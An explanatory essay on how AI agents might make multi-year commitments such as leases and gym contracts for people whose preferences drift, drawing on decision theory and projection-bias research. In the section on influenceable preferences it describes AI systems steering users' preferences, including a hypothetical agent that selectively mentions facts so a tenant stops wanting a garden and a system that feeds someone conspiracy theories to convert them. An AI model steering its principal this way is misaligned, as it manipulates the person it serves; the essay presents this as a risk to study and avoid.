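# How AI agents should make multi-year commitments for people whose preferences will change

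## What a multi-year commitment asks of an AI agent

A commitment is a contract or purchase that costs something to leave before its term ends. Examples include phone plans, leases, gym memberships, and savings accounts that pay a better rate because the money has to stay in them. People have mostly made these commitments themselves or with help from a relative, broker or lawyer. AI agents can now take over some of that work. This is difficult because the agent chooses something today that a person will live with for years, and the person may well want something else before the term ends.

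In economics and law, a principal is someone on whose behalf another acts. An AI agent's principal is the person who it acts for and who bears the cost of what it signs. If the agent signs a bad two-year contract, the principal pays the monthly bill, not the agent.

"AI agent" has no agreed definition. In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a paper for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe, Busch (2026) sets aside the usual textbook definition because it would include a thermostat. He uses a narrower one from the British government: an autonomous AI system that performs several steps in sequence to try to complete a high-level goal. For contracts, what distinguishes an AI agent from a chatbot is its ability to act: a chatbot can recommend a phone plan, while an agent can also buy it, sign for it or cancel it.

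### Four ordinary commitments

Exit cost is everything it takes to leave a commitment early: fees, remaining payments, lost benefits and effort. Suppose a gym offers a lower monthly price, $40, to anyone who signs for two years, and a member wants to leave after ten months. She has fourteen payments left, or $560, and the gym lets her go for half of that, $280. She also has to repay a $60 joining fee that the gym had waived, and she expects to spend two hours on letters and phone calls, which she values at $40 in total. Her exit cost is $380. A yearly software subscription works much the same way.

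If she no longer gets anything from the gym, she should pay the $380 to leave, since staying would cost her $560. Suppose, though, that she still goes now and then, and the visits are worth $15 a month to her. Over fourteen months that comes to $210, so she loses $350 by staying and $380 by leaving. She stays, even though she would never sign up today to pay $40 a month for something worth $15. Staying in an arrangement because leaving takes too much money, time or effort is called lock-in.

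A phone contract often includes a handset that the customer pays off monthly. A customer who leaves early may owe the rest of the handset's price, but she keeps the handset, so that part of the bill is not a penalty for leaving. An agent that reads only the figure on the supplier's cancellation page would overstate the cost of leaving.

A tenant who leaves a flat early may owe rent until the lease ends or the landlord finds someone new. Even where the law lets her leave cheaply, she still has to find another flat, hire a van and perhaps change a child's school, none of which appears in the lease.

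The fourth case is a savings product with an exit charge, such as a three-year deposit on which the bank keeps part of the interest if the saver withdraws early. Unlike in the other three cases, some savers like the charge, because it stops them from spending the money. So an agent cannot treat every exit cost as a defect to minimise.

### Why a good contract can turn bad

A contract that suited the principal when she signed it can stop suiting her for three different reasons. In the gym example, a rival gym may open across the road at half the price. She may find out that the pool is full every evening at the only hour when she can swim. Or she may take up cycling and lose interest in swimming.

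Prices changed in the first case, and in the second she learned something that was already true when she signed. Only the third case is preference drift, a change over time in what the principal wants.

These problems have different remedies. An agent can deal with price changes by comparing the market, and a long contract at a fixed price may even help because it protects the principal when prices rise. A trial can address ignorance, since a month of evening visits will show whether the pool is always full. A trial does much less against drift, because it shows how much she likes swimming this month but not how much she will like it in the second year. A shorter term, a cheaper way to cancel, or a good estimate of how long she will want to swim would help more.

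Real cases are often mixed. A gym member who stops going after three months may have discovered that she never liked gyms, or she may have liked this one and tired of it. Her attendance record looks the same either way, so to do better next time, an agent would have to ask her.

When new circumstances change what a principal wants, the change belongs with drift even if her deeper preferences stay the same, because a decision about a contract depends on whether she still wants what it covers. A tenant who takes a job in another city and wants to move has arguably not changed her preferences at all, since she wanted to live near her work before and still does. That objection is right about her deeper preference, but her lease is for one particular flat, which she no longer wants.

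### Four kinds of drift

Some changes in preference are short-lived fluctuations. After a miserable week at work, a principal tells her agent to book a year of weekend retreats, and by the following Thursday she has forgotten about it. Nobody can predict months ahead when such a mood will come, but an agent can predict that it will pass and that her desire for retreats will return to roughly its usual level. Fluctuations therefore cause most of their harm on the day of signing or cancelling, and waiting a little is often enough to deal with them.

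Habituation is the fading of a pleasure through repetition. A new streaming service is exciting for a month or two, until the subscriber has watched what she came for. An agent can forecast the direction of this change fairly easily and estimate its pace from how other subscribers behaved. But people also get used to things they would badly miss, such as fast broadband or a spare room. An agent that took a principal's silence or lack of enthusiasm as a sign of drift would cancel contracts she still wants.

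Preferences also change with age. A tenant who likes living above a bar at 25 may want somewhere quiet at 40. This change is slow, and an agent can partly predict its direction by looking at older people in similar circumstances. The comparison is imperfect because people born fifteen years apart differ for reasons other than age. The effect is small enough to ignore in a two-year phone contract, but it may be the largest of the four kinds of change in a fifteen-year savings product.

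The last kind of change follows an event such as a birth, a new job, a separation or an illness. It's the most abrupt, and for a lease probably the most expensive. The timing is often impossible to forecast for any one person, but some events, like the end of a degree or the birth of a baby, have an expected date well in advance. For others, an agent can use how often they happen to people in a similar position. The consequence is usually far easier to foresee than the event. An agent can't know whether a tenant will be offered a job abroad next year, but it can be fairly sure that she would want to give up the flat if she took one.

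Much of the drift in people's preferences can therefore be forecast, at least as a probability. People forecast it poorly on their own, partly because of projection bias, the tendency to expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones more than they will. That is one reason to hope an agent could help.

### What consumer agents can do in late 2026

Two of the largest technology companies now offer personal agents to consumers. Meta launched Muse in the United States on September 8. It can send emails, book travel, fill out forms in a browser and negotiate for the user, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). PYMNTS's *Consumer AI Agents Put the Subscription Economy on Notice* (2026) reports that it can also pay at checkout. OpenAI's agents are called "dots", and their tasks include scheduling meetings and making travel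 arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. On November 13 OpenAI gave them a means of payment, described in its *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). So far only American subscribers to the Pro plan can use it.

As Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*, a ChatGPT Wallet user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves each purchase with a face or fingerprint check, which leaves a record of what she allowed. OpenAI expects that users will eventually delegate purchases within set limits on spending, categories or time periods, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). Those limits suit one-off purchases better than contracts. A cap of $50 a month would allow a $40-a-month subscription whether it ran for one month or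 thirty-six, but the longer contract would commit the user to $1,440.

People can also use agents for personal finance. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes agents that Robinhood, an American broker, offers its users with a choice of OpenAI or Anthropic models. *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers* (Hong, 2026) reports that Scalable Capital's customers in Germany can set up savings plans with a few prompts to an AI assistant. Other companies block agents, including Amazon, United Airlines, Schwab and JPMorgan, according to Constantin.

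This fall the card company Visa told 22 AI shopping agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and sent each agent on 15 shopping trips. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or did not ask the right question, such as whether the television had to work with a games console. Wahba also reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them.

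Agents are improving quickly, and the 57% figure may soon be out of date. But the test was easy in one way, because the shopper wanted the television now and the agent only had to find out her current preferences. Before signing a two-year contract, an agent also has to judge whether those preferences will last.

### What changes when an agent signs

An agent has several advantages in making this kind of decision. Few people read the terms of a phone contract. Busch points out that agents don't suffer from information overload as people do, and that they can pick out the terms that bear on a particular consumer's preferences. An agent can also track every renewal date and act on it, so that subscriptions don't renew just because the customer forgot about them. Some sales tricks that work on people may not work on agents, such as countdown timers and buttons worded to shame the customer into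 staying. Busch expects this benefit but calls it plausible and unproven, and he warns that sellers may find new tricks aimed at agents.

The weakness is that the agent's knowledge of the principal can be out of date. Someone who signs for herself acts on her present wishes. If she lost interest in swimming last month, she will not renew her gym membership. An agent works from a record of instructions, past conversations and old purchases. Meta's *Introducing Muse* advertises that the agent learns from conversations what matters to its user. This surely makes it more useful, but everything it has learned that way dates from an earlier conversation. People use an agent so that they can leave it alone, and the longer they do, the older the record gets.

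An agent's diligence makes outdated preferences more harmful. A forgetful person often fails to act on an outdated wish, whereas an agent carries out an outdated instruction on schedule. The effort of signing up also used to limit how many commitments a person took on. An agent could accept ten contracts in an afternoon, each sensible given what the principal wanted months earlier.

A record can be more accurate than a person's memory. A gym member may believe that she swims every week when the entry log shows two visits since January. An agent can also update its record by asking her at the right moment what she wants now, but it still will not know what she will want in two years, because she does not know either.

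The company that runs an agent may sell its own products or take money from other sellers, and Busch notes that the consumer can hardly tell whether such interests shaped a recommendation. A long contract gives the company more to gain from steering her, because one decision brings in years of payments. Busch also finds that when an agent does something its principal did not expect, European consumer law gives little guidance on how to divide the loss between the consumer, the agent's provider and the seller. Until the law is clearer, a careful agent should assume that its principal will bear the loss.

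All this suggests an order for the decision, in which the earlier steps supply what the later ones need:

1. Settle whose wishes count if the principal of today and the principal of two years from now would disagree.
2. Estimate how long she will want the thing, allowing for the mistakes people make about their own future tastes.
3. Find out what it would cost to leave, under the contract and under the law.
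4. Compare the long term with a shorter or more flexible one, at prices that include the chance of leaving early.
5. Check whether she would be better off bound, as some savers are.
6. Show her the lock-in and get her authority before signing.
7. After signing, keep checking whether she still wants it, and renew, renegotiate or cancel accordingly.

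## Whose preferences count when they change

A woman of 27 asks her AI agent to find her a flat in the city centre and sign a three-year lease. She has just moved in with a partner, they talk about getting a dog, and most of her slightly older friends have left for the suburbs. The agent puts the chance that she will want a garden by 29 at 70%, though she has never mentioned gardens. It has to decide whether to act on the preferences she has now or the ones she will have in the third year of the lease.

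Suppose she has three options. She can take the flat for three years. She can take it for two years at a slightly higher rent and then either renew or move to a house with a garden. Or she can rent the house now for three years. The table gives invented scores, out of 30, for how she would judge each three-year arrangement as a whole if she comes to want a garden. At 29 she cares mostly about whether she has a garden by then, so two earlier years in the city hardly bother her.

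| Arrangement | Her score at 27 | Her score at 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat for three years | 30 | 6 |
| Flat for two years, then the house | 24 | 24 |
| House for three years | 12 | 27 |

### Serving what she wants now

An agent that serves her present wishes signs the three-year lease. She has said what she wants at 27, and the prediction that she will want a garden at 29 has a 30% chance of being wrong. An agent that overrides her request because it expects her to change also takes away her decision about how to live. She can also easily check whether the agent obeyed by comparing the lease with what she asked for.

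But her later self has to live with the result. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) imagines Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety if he pays in an extra £50 this month. Erik would love the trip now but probably won't enjoy it at ninety. If only his present tastes count, the £50 looks like a bargain.

A defender of obedience can answer that most 27-year-olds care how they will feel at 29, so their present wishes already include some concern for their later selves. That is often true, but the agent then has to find out how much a particular person cares, and it can't infer that from her request for a three-year lease.

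### Serving what she will want later

An agent could instead judge all three years by her tastes at 29 and rent the house straight away. Or it could judge each year by her tastes that year, which favours two years in the flat and then the house. Judging year by year sounds like common sense, since she has to live in each home with the tastes she has at the time.

But what she wants later depends partly on what the agent signs now. Pettigrew cites research in which police training changed recruits' values to fit the job. Similarly, three years in the city might keep her a city person, and a house might make her a gardener. If only later tastes count, the best lease may be the one that leaves her easiest to please, whatever it does to the things she cares about today. Pettigrew raises a version of this objection against giving every self an equal say. He calls it the Stoic objection, because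 the Stoics advised people to fit their desires to the world when they couldn't do the reverse. In his extreme case, a person makes peace with an oppressive society when she could have helped to change it, and in milder cases we say that someone has sold out.

Pettigrew thinks she should compare how much she would value life in each home, using the tastes she would have if she lived there. On this view, she shouldn't take the house just because she will be glad she did. At 29 she would be comparing it with the flat she gave up, using tastes that the house helped to form. Had she taken the flat, she might have been just as glad about that.

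### Serving what she would want if informed

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularized the "nudge", a way of presenting a choice that steers people without removing any options. They propose testing a nudge by asking whether the people it steers would judge themselves better off afterwards. Pettigrew (2022) specifies in *Nudging for changing selves* that the person judging has all the relevant evidence, has all the time she needs and makes none of the usual errors of reasoning. An agent could adopt the same standard and sign what the person it acts for would ask for if she knew everything it knows.

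This corrects her facts without changing her goals, and for plain facts it is surely right. If the agent knows that scaffolding will cover the flat's windows for a year, it shouldn't sign as though she knew too. Information does less to settle a conflict of tastes. She can know that she will want a garden and still care more about the next two years. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether it is irrational to discount the future heavily. In Pettigrew's example, a worker pays £140 a month into a pension and could pay £200. The worker's idealised self would approve of the increase only if such discounting is irrational. In such disputes, Pettigrew would nearly always go by the person's own view of what is rational.

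There may also be no informed preference to find. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Hausman (2022) objects that behavioural economics has found no stable ranking of options underneath people's errors, so removing the errors does not uncover one. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue that the test gives no single answer for life-changing choices, because people might be happy either way.

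### Weighing the selves against each other

Pettigrew's own answer compares a person to a corporation. The self who exists today is its chief executive, and she decides on behalf of every self the person has been or will be. Each possible future, s, includes how she will value that future at each point in her life. To score it, Pettigrew multiplies the value that each self puts on it, Uᵢ(s), by a weight for that self, αᵢ, and adds up the results:

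U(s) = α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)

The weights add up to 1. For each option, he then multiplies each future's score by its probability given that option and adds the results. He picks the option with the highest total. The probabilities come from the present self alone. All her selves want accurate beliefs, so none can complain if she uses her best current estimate, but they could complain if she used only her current values.

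Let w be the weight given to the 29-year-old's preferences, and suppose for now that the wish for a garden is certain to come. The three-year lease scores 30 − 24w, the two-year lease scores 24 whatever the weight, and the house scores 12 + 15w. The three-year lease scores highest if w is below 1/4, the house if w is above 4/5, and the two-year lease if w is in between.

In this version, the chance that she will want a garden is 70% again. If she stays a city person, she scores the three-year lease at 30 at both ages and the two-year lease at 28, because she renews it and pays a little more rent. With a 70% chance of wanting a garden, the two-year lease wins only if the 29-year-old's preferences get a weight of at least about 29%. With a 30% chance, they would need 44%. An agent therefore can't tell whether a forecast of changing preferences justifies a shorter lease until it knows how much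 the later self counts.

Pettigrew thinks a person has some duties when she sets the weights. Every self has a claim to some weight, unless its values are morally abhorrent. A self may have a claim to extra weight if the decision affects it more than it affects the others, or if it made sacrifices in the past. If she went without holidays at 24 to save the deposit for a place in the city, her 24-year-old self may deserve extra weight. Beyond these duties, she may favour the selves she feels close to. A 27-year-old who can't recognise herself in the suburban gardener she may become can give that future self much less weight, but not zero.

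Weighing also works in a case where a simpler rule fails. That rule is to choose whatever the person prefers both before and after the change. Pettigrew describes someone who values parenthood at 128 and a childless life at 120. If he becomes a parent, he will value parenthood at 12 and childlessness at 8. He prefers parenthood at both times, yet having a child would leave him with a life he values far less. With three-quarters of the weight on his present self, parenthood scores 99 and a childless life scores 120, so he should stay childless.

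The method is hard to apply. Scores from different ages have to share a scale, so that 24 points at age 27 mean the same as 24 points at age 29. The result can also depend on how detailed the descriptions of the outcomes are. In one of Pettigrew's examples, adopting a child scores 2 and not adopting scores 1, but once the description includes whether the child turns out introverted or extroverted, adopting scores 0 and not adopting scores 1. Pettigrew replies that one level of detail is the right one, but an agent would still have to identify it.

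An agent's most serious difficulty is that its principal has probably never set any weights. It could look for clues in what she says and her past choices, but Pettigrew admits that such knowledge is hard to get. If the agent guesses the weights, it can justify choosing any of the three homes.

### Experiences she cannot value in advance

Every answer except plain obedience needs an estimate of how she will value something later. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't make this estimate for some experiences. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul argues that nobody knows what being a parent is like before becoming one, so a person can't put a value on it beforehand or use standard decision theory to choose whether to have a child. A review of Paul's book *Transformative Experience* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes her view that the problem is "doubly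 serious" because the experience can also change the person's preferences.

Someone who grew up with a garden knows what having one is like. But if she comes to want a garden because she has had a child, the value of the lease depends on the experience of having a child, which is the kind of experience Paul has in mind.

Pettigrew replies that a prospective parent can treat her future values as one more thing she is uncertain about. Suppose 10% of parents value parenthood at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12. If she has no reason to think she is unusual, parenthood's expected value for her is 1 + 1.8 − 3.6, or −0.8, and she can compare that with the alternative without knowing what parenthood feels like. *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) adds that new experiences resemble familiar ones, which often gives people enough partial knowledge to make a reasonable estimate.

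Paul answers that someone who decides this way is alienated from her own choice, because she has relied on facts about other people instead of her own perspective. Pettigrew replies that such a person consults the statistics because they are evidence about herself. The philosopher Sarah Moss worries instead that the figures may differ for parents in general, parents of the person's age and parents in her city. On Moss's view, if the person can't rule out the other groups, her estimate doesn't amount to knowledge.

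He seems right about that, but while a woman who looks up the figures and then decides has made the decision herself, she hasn't if her agent looks them up and signs without telling her. Paul's complaint is therefore weak against an agent that uses statistics to advise its principal, and much stronger against one that acts on them without the principal's knowledge.

### When the agent can change what she wants

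So far her tastes have changed because of her partner, her friends or her home, but an agent that talks to her every day could change them too. AI researchers usually model a system that acts over time as a Markov decision process. The model includes the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores every step. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

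The standard model has one fixed reward function, but *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets it change. In the paper's model, a person has a cognitive state, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move her from one θ to another. The same action can therefore earn different rewards depending on which θ is used to evaluate it, and the model doesn't specify which to use.

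The rival answers correspond to different choices of θ. A system can score each moment by her θ at that moment, or score everything by her θ at the start, her θ at the end, or one privileged θ, such as that of her informed self. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either risks influencing her in ways she wouldn't want or is too cautious to be practical.

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first scores the exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, who scores it at +100. A system that scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on every later one. Its total is positive from the third step on, so it converts him.

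Scoring by Bob's initial θ avoids this if he starts as a sceptic. If he starts as a believer, the system keeps feeding him conspiracy theories and converts him again if he later returns to his old views. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". It would keep a tenant wanting her flat, whereas ordinary lock-in would only keep her there after she stopped wanting it. Asking her again periodically may not help, because by then she may sincerely say she wants to stay as she is.

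A long lease gives the agent more reason for this kind of steering. Suppose the agent has signed for three years, and the company behind it trains it to keep her satisfied from month to month. It can't give her fourth-floor flat a garden, but it can make her want one less. Without saying anything false, it might recommend new restaurants nearby, stop mentioning friends' barbecues and bring up suburban train delays whenever she complains about the flat.

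An AI system can change a person's preferences without anyone intending it to. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about simple cases with two sets of preferences and a one-way change between them. Suppose a system scores each step by the preferences the person has at that step. If it can earn more reward per step in the long run after the change than it ever could without it, it will cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. Limiting the system to short-term planning doesn't solve the problem, because some influence, such as clickbait, increases reward immediately.

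It would also be hard to detect. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often come to value an option more simply because they chose it, especially if their initial preferences were weak. A tenant who grows fond of her flat may have done so without any influence from her agent.

### Why the safest rule recommends doing nothing

Carroll and colleagues also propose a rule that protects the person under every set of preferences she could come to have. A policy qualifies only if it is at least as good as inaction when judged by each of these sets of preferences. From the qualifying policies, the system picks one that no other qualifying policy can improve on by one set of preferences without being worse by another.

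Suppose that inaction means she stays in her shared flat on a monthly contract, which she would score 20 at age 27 and 15 at age 29. The three-year lease fails because she would score it only 6 at 29. The house fails because she would score it only 12 at 27. The two-year lease passes because she would score it 24 at both ages.

If we add a third version of her, who takes a job abroad at 28 and scores the two-year lease at 5 and the monthly contract at 25, the two-year lease fails as well. Every version she could become has a veto, however unlikely that version is. The more versions there are, the more options fail. Only inaction never fails, because it can't do worse than itself. But inaction can still harm her, for example by leaving her without a home if her current tenancy ends next month.

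Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, respond to changing preferences by rejecting preferences as the target of alignment. They want a general-purpose assistant to meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people with a stake in it should negotiate. A good human assistant who received this request would presumably mention the garden, rather than silently sign for three years or rent the house instead. This approach rules out the worst behaviour without requiring a theory of changing selves, but it does not fully answer whose preferences count, because two good assistants might still disagree about how hard to press the point.

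Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence people, and think that a rule which mostly recommends inaction makes alignment trivial. They note that even asking people what they prefer can shape the answer. They would let a system pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being within five limits:

- It should avoid setting her short-term wants against her longer-term commitments, such as saving for a house.
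- At the end of the period, she should not look back and wish it had taken some readily available alternative.
- It may shift her preferences only so far in total, and only so fast, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline, such as minimal intervention.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- The less certain it is about her preferences, the more it should keep her options open.

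The last limit favours the two-year lease without requiring a weight for each self. But Kanwal and Tran's proposal is an untested sketch. They don't say how much influence is too much or how to measure it. Their second limit also relies on the judgement of her final self, whom the agent has had years to influence, so the third limit matters a great deal.

### A working default

None of these answers is good enough to automate on its own, so the agent needs a default. A sensible one is to tell her what it expects and then follow her instruction. In this case, it tells her that she will probably want a garden by age 29, that a two-year lease is available, and what the extra rent would be. If she still wants three years, it signs for three years. Pettigrew may be right that she owes her later self's preferences some weight, but she didn't hire the agent to enforce that duty.

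Sometimes she will leave the length of the lease to the agent. The agent then has to decide how much weight to give each self, and a simple choice is each self's share of the term. If the wish for a garden arrives at 29, the later self lives through one year of the three and gets a weight of 1/3. With a 70% chance of drift, the two-year lease scores 25.2 and the three-year lease 24.4. These scores are guesses, so the gap is too small to decide between the leases, and the agent should compare how bad each mistake would be. The two-year lease leaves her 2 points worse off if she stays a city person, but the three-year lease leaves her 29-year-old self 18 points worse off if she comes to want a garden, so the agent should take the shorter lease.

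After signing the lease, the agent should not try to change her tastes to suit it. It can tell her about train delays and houses for rent, but the lease it signed shouldn't affect what it mentions. Pettigrew objects to governments shaping goals their citizens haven't yet settled, and suggests that the objection may apply to any actor with great power over a person's life. A company whose agent reads her messages and pays her bills could have such power.

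This default doesn't suit people who want to restrict their own future choices, like Derek Parfit's young Russian nobleman, who signs away his future estates because he expects to grow conservative. Others would reject it outright. A strict believer in obedience would say that she asked the agent to find a lease, not to predict what she will want. A paternalist who thinks gardens are good for people would rent the house. Pettigrew would probably find weighting preferences by time too crude, since it ignores past sacrifices and how close she feels to her later self. Paul could object that if she leaves the decision to the agent, it will be determined by statistics about other people.

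Her 29-year-old self may object too, if she is stuck in a flat that her younger self insisted on. The agent can show her that she heard the forecast and chose the flat anyway. She may reply that she is no longer the person who made that choice, and the default gives the agent no good answer to that.

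## Why people misjudge what they will want later

The simplest way for an agent to find out how long its principal will want a flat or a gym membership is to ask her. Her answer is useful because she knows things about herself that no record contains, but projection bias makes her forecast too close to what she wants when asked. How far the agent can rely on her answer depends on how large this error is and what triggers it.

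### How projection bias works

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin gave projection bias its standard mathematical form in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003). On their account, people usually know which way their tastes will move but underestimate how far. Someone who plans a summer holiday in January knows that July will be warm, and still picks somewhere too hot because she is cold while she chooses. Their formula for her prediction is:

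ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′)

- c is what she will have, such as a week by the sea or a month of swimming.
- s is the state she will be in when she has it. A state can be anything that shapes her tastes, including hunger, mood, habit and what she has grown used to.
- s′ is the state she is in now, while she makes the prediction.
- u(c, s) is the utility, or benefit, that she will really get from c when the time comes.
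- u(c, s′) is the utility she would get from c with her present tastes.
- ũ(c, s | s′) is the utility she predicts for that later time, given her state now.
- α is the strength of the bias, a number from 0 to 1.

If α is 0, she predicts her future utility correctly. If α is 1, she expects to want exactly what she wants today. If α is between 0 and 1, she expects her tastes to change but underestimates how much.

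Suppose a gym costs $40 a month. Swimming is worth $80 a month to a new member in her enthusiastic first week, but it will be worth only $15 a month in her second year. If she gives her current valuation a weight (α) of 0.4, she predicts that swimming will be worth 0.6 × $15 + 0.4 × $80, or $41 a month, in the second year. She has allowed for 60% of the fall, but she still signs up for the second year because $41 is more than the $40 fee.

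The formula applies to any change in taste, whether a mood passes, a novelty wears off or someone slowly learns to like coffee. Loewenstein and colleagues admit that it is too simple for general use. It has a single α for everything, though a person might predict thirst well and a drug craving badly. It also makes the error equally strong in both directions, but perhaps people who have just eaten can imagine hunger better than hungry people can imagine being full. Loewenstein and colleagues also assume that people don't notice the error while making it. People may still know about it in general, like a shopper who never goes to the supermarket hungry.

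### Choosing a snack a week ahead

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) ran an experiment that fits the formula closely. They offered 200 employees of several workplaces in Amsterdam a free snack to be delivered in exactly a week, and asked each person to choose between fruit and something unhealthy, such as crisps or a Mars bar. Half chose late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry, and half chose straight after lunch. In each half, 50 people would get the snack late in the afternoon and 50 after lunch. The table gives the percentage who chose an unhealthy snack.

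| | Will be hungry when it arrives | Will have just eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Just eaten when choosing | 56% | 26% |

Two of these groups would be as hungry next week as they were when they chose, so they didn't have to imagine a different appetite. If we take their choices as true preferences, 78% of hungry people and 26% of people who have eaten want the unhealthy snack. People who were hungry now but would have eaten next week should then have chosen it 26% of the time, but they chose it 42% of the time. (One of Read and van Leeuwen's tables implies 44%, which makes little difference.) They allowed for most of the change in their appetite, but not all of it. People who had just eaten but would be hungry next week made the opposite mistake, choosing the unhealthy snack 56% of the time instead of 78%.

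If we crudely treat these percentages as utilities, α is about 0.31 for the hungry choosers and 0.42 for the others. With groups of 50, that difference is too small to mean much. Experience had not removed the error, even though these people had gone from full to hungry thousands of times.

A week later, Read and van Leeuwen brought the snacks and let everyone choose again. Of those who had asked for fruit, between 62% and 82%, depending on the group, now took something unhealthy. Projection bias can't explain this, because it happened even among people who had been just as hungry when they first chose as they were a week later. They could tell how they would feel, but they expected to show more restraint than they did. This is present bias, which calls for different remedies from projection bias.

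Both errors also appeared in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, in which 100 people decided over seven weeks how many dull transcription tasks to do for various wages. Because of present bias, they chose 10 to 12% fewer tasks when the work was for today than when it was for any later date. Projection bias changed the number they chose by 4 to 12%.

People also misjudge slower changes. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a survey in which people without kidney disease guessed that life on dialysis would rate 0.39 on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health). Dialysis patients rated it 0.56. Another team followed people on the waiting list for a kidney transplant. A year later, those who had received a transplant were less happy with their lives than they had predicted, and those still waiting were happier than they had predicted. In a third study,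 healthy people's guesses came closer to the patients' ratings after the researchers prompted them to think about how people adapt. An agent could try the same kind of prompt.

Noise, which matters to tenants, may be an exception. People expect to get used to it, but some studies find that it irritates them more over time. An agent should be wary when a principal says she will soon stop noticing the noise from the bar downstairs.

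### Why people end up buying too much

Loewenstein and colleagues show why buying too much and buying too little don't cancel out when a buyer has many chances to buy and few to undo a purchase, even if people project their good and bad moods equally.

Take a tent that will last D days and costs P. How much the owner enjoys having it varies at random from day to day, around an average of μ̄. The tent is really worth D × μ̄ − P to her, and how she feels about camping on the day she visits the shop is irrelevant. With projection bias, her feeling that day, μₜ, leaks into the sum, and she believes the tent is worth:

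D × μ̄ + α × D × (μₜ − μ̄) − P

Suppose the tent lasts 100 days, is worth $1 a day on average and costs $120. Buying it would lose her $20. On one day in ten, when the sun is out and a friend has just come back from the mountains, a tent seems worth $2 a day to her. On the other nine it seems worth about 89 cents. Let α be 0.3. On an ordinary day she values the purchase at 100 − 3 − 120, a loss of $23, so she doesn't buy the tent. On a sunny day she values it at 100 + 30 − 120, a gain of $10, so she buys it.

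If she visits the shop only once, she has a 10% chance of going on a sunny day and mistakenly buying the tent. If she passes the shop on twenty separate days, the chance that at least one of them is sunny is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, and one sunny day is enough for her to buy the tent.

The opposite mistake, not buying something worth having, corrects itself. If a gloomy day puts her off a tent worth buying, she can come back tomorrow, and she will go without it for good only if she feels gloomy at every visit. So over many visits she buys nearly everything she should and a good deal that she shouldn't.

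As with the tent, she can decline a two-year contract many times but needs to sign it only once. Loewenstein and colleagues suspect that sellers know this. Sales hype, cheerful music and one-click ordering all help sellers close a sale before the buyer's mood passes. A gym that charged for each visit would earn money only on the days when people felt like coming. Selling memberships lets it collect a year or two of payments from someone who may have felt enthusiastic for only one evening.

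The result assumes that moods vary around a steady average, and it changes if the average moves. If a novelty wears off, as with the streaming service in the first section, people overbuy even more. But projection bias may also lead someone who has never had a garden to underestimate how much she will come to like one, and so to commit too little. An agent therefore has to judge whether a person's taste for something is likely to grow or fade before treating the bias as a reason to prefer a short contract.

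### Why buyers expect to return things

Buyers often reassure themselves that they can return a purchase. But expecting to return it if they stop wanting it is another prediction about their own tastes, and they tend to make the same mistake as when they decided to buy.

People value an object more once they own it, which economists call the endowment effect. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had received a coffee mug wanted $6.37 on average to sell it, while people without one would pay $1.85. The experimenters then paid each group for guessing the other group's price. The people without mugs guessed that owners would ask $4.39. They understood that owning a mug makes people want more for it, but they underestimated how much, and their guess covered only 56% of the difference between the two prices.

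In an earlier experiment, people predicted their own behaviour rather than other people's. The experimenters showed them a mug, told them to imagine owning it, and asked what they would sell it for. Then they gave them the mug and asked again. People named higher prices once they owned it.

She presumably makes the same mistake when she orders a coat that she can return. She expects to see it in two weeks as she does now, as something she could take or leave. But by then it will be her coat, and sending it back will feel like a loss. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that people buy with a false sense that they can reverse the purchase, and that this makes money-back guarantees cheaper for shops to offer.

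These experiments used mugs rather than phone contracts, and nobody in them had to ring a call centre. Still, when a user says "I can always cancel", an agent shouldn't assume she is likely to, even if the contract allows it.

### Coats, cars and insurance

Coffee mugs and snacks are cheap, and people may take more care over larger purchases. To test this, economists have looked for real sales in which the buyer's state on the day shouldn't affect a sensible decision. Weather suits these tests well because it changes daily and buyers can't control it.

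In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) studied catalogue orders for cold-weather items. A winter coat lasts for years, so the temperature on the day it is ordered has almost no bearing on how useful it will be. If cold days still make people overrate coats, they should return more of the coats they order on those days. Conlin and colleagues found that an order-day temperature 30°F lower raises the probability of a return by 3.95%, which would take a return rate of 10% to about 10.4%.

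The effect is small, but returns probably understate the mistake because they include only buyers who noticed they didn't want the coat and bothered to send it back. Buyers who had grown attached to the coat by then, or who left it in the cupboard, look like satisfied customers.

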